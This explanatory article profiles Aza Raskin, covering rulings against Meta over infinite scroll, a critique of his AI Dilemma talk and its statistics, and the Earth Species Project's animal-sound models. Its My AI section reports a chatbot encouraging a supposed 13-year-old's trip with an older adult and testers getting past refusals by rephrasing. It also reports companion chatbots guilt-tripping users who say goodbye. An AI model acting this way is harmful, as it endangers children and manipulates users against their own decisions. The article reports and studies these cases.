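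He also ordered Meta to show safety information regularly to users in New Mexico and to pay $567 million on top of the jury's penalty, most of it for treating young people. The state had asked for a fund covering 15 years, but he limited it to five.

The judge's refusal to appoint an independent child safety monitor is a bad sign for the latency sanction. He objected that the monitor would have had to choose which harms to measure and what level was acceptable, and said he wanted objective requirements. A court can easily measure a delay, but Raskin's plan also needs an agreed measure of harm to determine when the delay should change, and Raskin has not proposed one.

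Specialists disagreed about how much the omissions mattered. In *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley said she was disappointed that the judge had left out autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithms, which she considers very important causes of problematic use. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, said it was unclear which features did most harm, and that the evidence for any one of them would be weaker than for the combination. Livingstone's view fits the experiments on scrolling better, and it makes an order against infinite scroll alone harder to justify.

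### Appeals, settlements and new laws

Meta said it would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). If it pays a bond, the five-year period for its obligations stops running until the appeals are over. No appeal court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. (The $25 billion that a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico in October, reported in Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), concerned privacy and content moderation on Facebook and is a separate matter.)

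A Los Angeles verdict dealt more directly with infinite scroll. In March, a jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and awarded $6 million, Scientific American reported. Meta was appealing by July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The largest case ended in a settlement. Twenty-nine states had accused Meta of building infinite scroll and other features to keep children on its apps, and Meta agreed to settle after the trial began on 18 August, TechSpot reported. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) put the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion, covering 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Its terms include a two-hour daily limit that only parents can turn off and compulsory breaks for children, according to Canadian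 Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. A compulsory break is a stopping cue, so on this point the settlement came closer to Raskin's ideas than the judgment did, and it reached far more children.

Legislators have tried to restrict infinite scroll itself, with little success in the United States. Senator Josh Hawley's 2019 bill to ban it never became law. Utah passed a law in 2024 that required platforms to turn off endless scrolling and autoplay on minors' accounts, but a federal judge blocked it that September on First Amendment grounds, before it took effect. California restricts feeds that use minors' personal data to choose posts for them, so a chronological feed can still scroll endlessly.

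Meta is challenging the California law. MLex's *Meta seeks stay of Calif. social-media addiction law pending appeal* (2026) reported that Meta asked in August for a halt to the law during its appeal, after a court had concluded that the company was unlikely to show that its feeds are expressive. If that conclusion survives, the First Amendment may leave more room to regulate feeds than Judge Biedscheid assumed when he was cautious about algorithms in the New Mexico case.

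The European Union has come closest to what Raskin wants. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It named infinite scroll among the causes and suggested that TikTok disable it over time. The finding does not bind TikTok, which can contest it. But the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and, unlike Judge Biedscheid, can apply the same rules to a platform's largest competitors.

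## Raskin on AI: The AI Dilemma and the Earth Species Project

Courts and legislators took up infinite scroll only after billions of people had got used to it. Raskin and Harris wanted governments and companies to act sooner on AI. On 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4, they gave a talk called *The AI Dilemma* to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco. Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma* reproduces the video's description. Harris later said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that he and Raskin had prepared by interviewing the top 100 people in AI that January.

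### Three rules and a second contact

The Singju Post also published a transcript of the talk with the speakers labelled. Raskin presented the three rules on which the argument rests:

1. Inventing a new technology creates new responsibilities. Americans did not need a legal right to privacy, for example, until mass-produced cameras went on sale.
2. If the technology gives people power, it starts a race.
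3. If nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy.

Harris applied the rules to social media, which he called humanity's first contact with AI. The algorithms that choose posts are fairly simple, but companies competing for attention had used them on everyone, and he blamed them for addiction, polarisation and the "breakdown of democracy". The second contact was with generative models, which produce text, images and sound. Raskin called the two "curation AI" and "creation AI". By the time people understood the first, politics, journalism and teenagers' friendships depended on it. Harris and Raskin hoped to deal with the second before the same thing happened.

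Raskin also explained that since 2017 researchers had been using one kind of model, the transformer, for almost everything. It treats text, images, sound or DNA as a sequence and learns to predict the missing pieces, so an advance in one field quickly helps the others. He gave most of the alarming examples too, including software that copies a voice from three seconds of audio and an imagined system called AlphaPersuade, which would practise persuasion against itself as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had practised Go.

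Harris proposed that companies continue their research but slow down public releases, and that they show a model is safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. Raskin added that developers should check who is getting a powerful model and should be liable if it leaks and does harm. Two weeks later, both men went considerably further by signing an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology.

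Slower releases would make it harder for scammers to get new tools, but they would also give outsiders less chance to find a model's faults while its developer built stronger models in private. OpenAI has defended releasing models gradually for a similar reason.

### Half of AI researchers

Near the beginning of the talk and again near the end, Harris cited its best-known statistic, that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. He asked whether the audience would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds. Raskin did not present the figure, but that month he co-wrote a *New York Times* essay with Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari that included a version of it.

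The source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 authors from two machine learning conferences and received 738 responses. Each person saw only some of the questions. The relevant one, which 162 people answered, asked how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. Harris did not mention disempowerment or that the question had no time limit.

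Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, called the claim false in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She pointed out that "half of AI researchers" meant 81 people. She also objected to the vague wording, the low response rate and AI Impacts' ties to organisations that worry about existential risk.

Her point about the number of respondents is weaker now. A random sample of 162 would already have a margin of error of only about eight percentage points, and AI Impacts soon ran a larger survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 661 people answered the same question in 2023, and the median was again 10%. Across three versions of the extinction question, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more.

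The wording is a bigger problem. Other respondents were asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5% in both years. It should have been at least as high as the median for loss of control, which is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap might be noise, or that a more specific story might feel more plausible. The gap reappeared with much larger groups, so the second explanation looks better.

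Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calculates that people who dropped out partway could hardly have changed the 2023 medians, but this doesn't show whether the 85% who never took the survey would have changed them.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in 2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use. A researcher can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10% chance and name something else first. But the contrast with surveys that ask for a probability suggests that many people who give an alarming one do not spend much time worrying about it.

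The plane comparison is therefore too strong. Aircraft engineers can base their estimates on tests and crash records, whereas *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cautions that its participants have no known skill at forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, which is a reason to discount both their low and high estimates.

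Harris could have accurately said that about half of the researchers who answered put at least a 10% chance on losing control of AI with catastrophic and permanent results, which is still alarming. Campaigners were not alone in their concern. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

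Weiss-Blatt's wider complaint was that the talk portrayed AI as a monster and distracted people from real problems such as deepfakes and bias. Raskin partly answered this in the talk itself, saying that an AI that outsmarts and kills everyone was "not what we're here to talk about", and most of his examples were about fraud, surveillance and manipulation. But the talk used extinction to frame everything else, which makes this defence awkward.

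### Abilities that appeared from nowhere

Raskin's boldest claims were about emergence. He showed charts of language models that kept failing at arithmetic as they grew until, "at some point, boom", they could do it. He said no one could predict when this would happen.

That was a fair summary of the research in March 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, had described dozens of such cases in 2022. They defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger models, and impossible to predict by extending the trend from the smaller models.

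A month after the talk, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer counts, and errors in different digits are independent, its score is *p*⁵:

| Accuracy per digit | Chance of a perfect answer |
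|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then shoots up. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

But in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which, even with smoother scoring, models stayed at chance level until their general ability to predict text passed a threshold. Raskin's claim that nobody can predict these abilities is now too strong as a general rule, though it remains true of some. The practical worry also remains despite the Stanford argument, because someone who needs correct sums cares whether the answer is exactly right.

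His example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking, has held up less well. He said that by November 2022 a GPT model had almost the strategic level of a nine-year-old. The claim came from a new paper by the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had tested models on stories about people with false beliefs. Within weeks, Tomer Ullman of Harvard showed that small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, could make the model fail. Kosinski then added control stories to rule out lucky guesses. In the 2024 version of his paper, the same November 2022 model solved only 20% of the tasks, while the newer GPT-4 solved 75% and matched six-year-olds.

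Raskin was more accurate about the general speed of AI progress. He expected models to score close to 100% on a test of competition mathematics within the year. They passed 80% in 2023 and have since gone far beyond competition problems.

He also predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election", after which whoever had more computing power would win. There is no good evidence that computing power decided elections that year. But his underlying concern about persuasion has some support. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual, which Raskin had stressed, made much less difference. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

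### From My AI to the race to intimacy

The part of the talk most clearly Raskin's was an experiment he had done that day. Snapchat had just introduced My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology and pinned to the top of a user's list of friends. Raskin pretended to be a 13-year-old girl who had met a man 18 years older and was going on a trip with him for her birthday. My AI replied that it sounded like fun. When the supposed girl said she and the man were discussing sex, it advised her to wait until she was ready and to be safe, but it also suggested candles and music, and it never warned her about him.

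Harris publicised the screenshots in a tweet preserved in *Snapchat's My AI Reported for Lacking Protection for Children* (2023). Others soon got similar results. A mother who posed as a 13-year-old told WSVN, a Florida television station, that My AI had said it was 26 and told her that "age is just a number". The *Washington Post* posed as a 15-year-old and easily got past the safeguards, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Snapchat’s AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet*. Two years later, Plugged In reported in *My AI* that the chatbot often refused at first but complied when testers rephrased the question.

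Harris made the immediate danger sound larger than it was by mentioning that about 100 million Snapchat users were under 25. Fortune (2023) reported that only subscribers paying $3.99 a month could use My AI at that point, though Snap planned to extend it to everyone. Snap had also warned that the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything".

Raskin wrongly presented his test of My AI as an example of emergent capabilities, when the chatbot had simply agreed with whatever the user told it. But the test was strong evidence that Snap had released a product to teenagers without making it safe for them, and anyone with a subscription could check the result.

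Just before describing the test, Raskin predicted that the competition for attention would become a "race to intimacy", won by whichever chatbot had the "primary intimate relationship in your life". This now looks like the most perceptive thing he said in the talk. In 2025 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how chatbots on six popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases the chatbot tried to keep them talking, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In the researchers' experiments, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

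Infinite scroll only removes a stopping cue, the end of the page. These chatbots replied with arguments against leaving when users had already decided to stop and had given their own cue by saying goodbye.

The effects of heavy use on people are less clear. In a four-week study of 981 participants by MIT and OpenAI, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues found that those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

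The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* (April 2026) makes intimacy part of CHT's programme. One of its seven principles is that AI design should centre on human well-being, with special protection for children from chatbots that seem human. Other principles include a duty of care for AI companies and international limits on AI. In 2023 the pair mainly wanted to delay releases. The roadmap covers far more, including jobs, privacy and the concentration of power. Two members of CHT's policy team, Camille Carlton and Pete Furlong, presented it in *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* (2026), so it is safer to treat it as the organisation's position than as Raskin's own work.

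Raskin's most prominent recent appearance is in *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, from Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan, introduces him as one of the film's "heavily featured" experts. The documentary also includes interviews with the heads of leading AI companies. In 2023 Raskin had asked his audience to imagine a televised discussion between those executives and safety experts. The film comes fairly close to that, although the participants speak to the director and not to each other.

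### How far social media is a guide

Raskin's comparison fits companion apps well. Their owners gain when people stay longer, so his rule that incentives eat intentions applies much as it did to the feed. The rule is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because the owner pays for the computing power behind every answer, and a heavy user on a fixed subscription can lose the company money. CHT argues that longer conversations still supply valuable data. OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives it a more familiar reason to want people to spend more time there.

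The race to release products is another real similarity. In the NBC interview *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences, tech experts warn*, Harris said that companies could not deploy AI so quickly "and also get it right". The race does not depend on engagement, since a company selling software to hospitals could cut corners for the same reason.

The comparison fails for the gravest risks. The social media feed did roughly what its owners wanted, which was to keep people looking, although Harris, in another interview transcribed by The Singju Post, described the AI behind it as misaligned and said it "went rogue". But a company gains nothing from a model that helps a stranger build a weapon or escapes its developer's control, so changing how the company makes money would not remove either danger.

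The remedies also differ. New Mexico could sue Meta over harm that had built up for years, and a judge could then order changes. Nobody could sue or order changes after a catastrophe on the scale Harris described, so the case for testing before release is stronger for AI than it was for infinite scroll. Raskin's liability proposal would work best for harms like those from My AI, where victims can be identified and the company survives to pay.

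The talk also took for granted the first half of its comparison, that a simple technology had "broken" humanity. Allcott and colleagues estimated that digital addiction accounts for about a third of social media use. If that is right, the harm is serious but falls well short of the talk's claim.

### Listening to animals

Research in 2017 on translating human languages without a dictionary inspired the Earth Species Project. A computer places each word in an abstract space, with words that people use in similar ways close together. The resulting shapes for English and Spanish are so alike that the computer can rotate one onto the other and find many of the translations. Raskin wondered whether the method could also work for whales.

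It is a big leap, because English and Spanish speakers talk about much the same world and nobody knows whether whale calls contain anything like words. ESP's best-known model does something more modest. NatureLM-audio answers written questions about recordings, such as which species is calling. Robinson, Miron and colleagues (2024), in *NatureLM-audio*, built it from three parts:

1. An audio encoder turns the recording into numbers that represent its sounds.
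2. A second network condenses those numbers into a form that a language model can use alongside text.
3. The language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, writes the answer.

During training, the system sees a recording and a question for which people have already supplied the answer. It learns by reducing this loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, z, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here x is the question, z is the condensed sound and yₜ is the next piece of the correct answer. The loss is high when the model gives that piece a low probability. ESP first trained the model only to name species, using large public archives of recordings. It then added other tasks, such as telling a bird's call from its song, as well as human speech and music.

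For the main test, the researchers left 200 species out of the model's training data but included close relatives of each. The model named the right species 34.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Another test, which the model had not been trained for, was to tell whether a recording contained one zebra finch or several. A version trained without speech and music was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. A version trained with them was right 67.7% of the time, apparently helped by having learned to count human speakers.

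ESP's newest work shows how much such models still miss. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader test in October and a training set of 44 million pairs of audio and text. The researchers trained a separate version of NatureLM-audio for each of four groups of tasks. One version matched crow calls to examples 71.5% of the time, up from 24% before the extra training. Another became much better at identifying which species in a recording had called first, but slightly worse at counting the species. The researchers advise users to have experts check the results, since an invented species or behaviour could mislead conservation decisions.

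None of this is translation. In "AI and the Doctor Dolittle Challenge" (2023), Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University argued that to communicate with an animal, a machine must use the animal's own signals, do so in several contexts, and produce a response like the one another animal of that species would get. A robot that imitates the honeybee's dance can direct bees to food, but it covers only one context.

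NatureLM-audio does not try to meet the last condition. When it labels a sound as an alarm call, it is applying a category it learned from humans, and other animals may pay attention to something else in the sound. *Animals as Communication Partners* also questions translation as a goal, describing human language as one form of communication among many and "not its apex". ESP's models can still help biologists find which calls accompany which behaviour, but the biologists then need to play calls back to the animals to test their interpretation.

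Raskin has warned about this step, saying in interviews that AI may produce convincing calls before anyone knows what they mean. Humpback whales learn songs from each other, and new songs can spread across an ocean, so a synthetic one might spread too and disrupt a culture much older than ours. He has called for international rules on communicating with other species. Robinson and colleagues also warned that AI systems might interfere with animals' behaviour, but they listed animal sound synthesis among the things they hoped to explore. The risk is hard to avoid because the experiment that could show understanding could also do harm.

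Raskin sees no conflict between building AI and warning about it. He told the 2023 audience that there was "a huge part of this stuff that I really love and believe in", and said he objected to how companies were releasing it. ESP is a nonprofit that makes research tools, so it has no advertisers to satisfy and little reason to keep anyone online, which is an important difference by his own account of what went wrong with infinite scroll.

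His position on open models is harder to reconcile with ESP's work. In the talk he cited the leak of Meta's first Llama model as a reason for developers to control who gets their technology. ESP built NatureLM-audio on a later Llama that Meta had released for anyone to download, and released its own model the same way. A small model that identifies birds is far less dangerous than the systems Raskin had in mind, but Robinson and colleagues acknowledged that poachers could use it to find endangered species. Plachouras and colleagues later left endangered species out of one of their main sources of recordings, but said this only partly reduced the risk.
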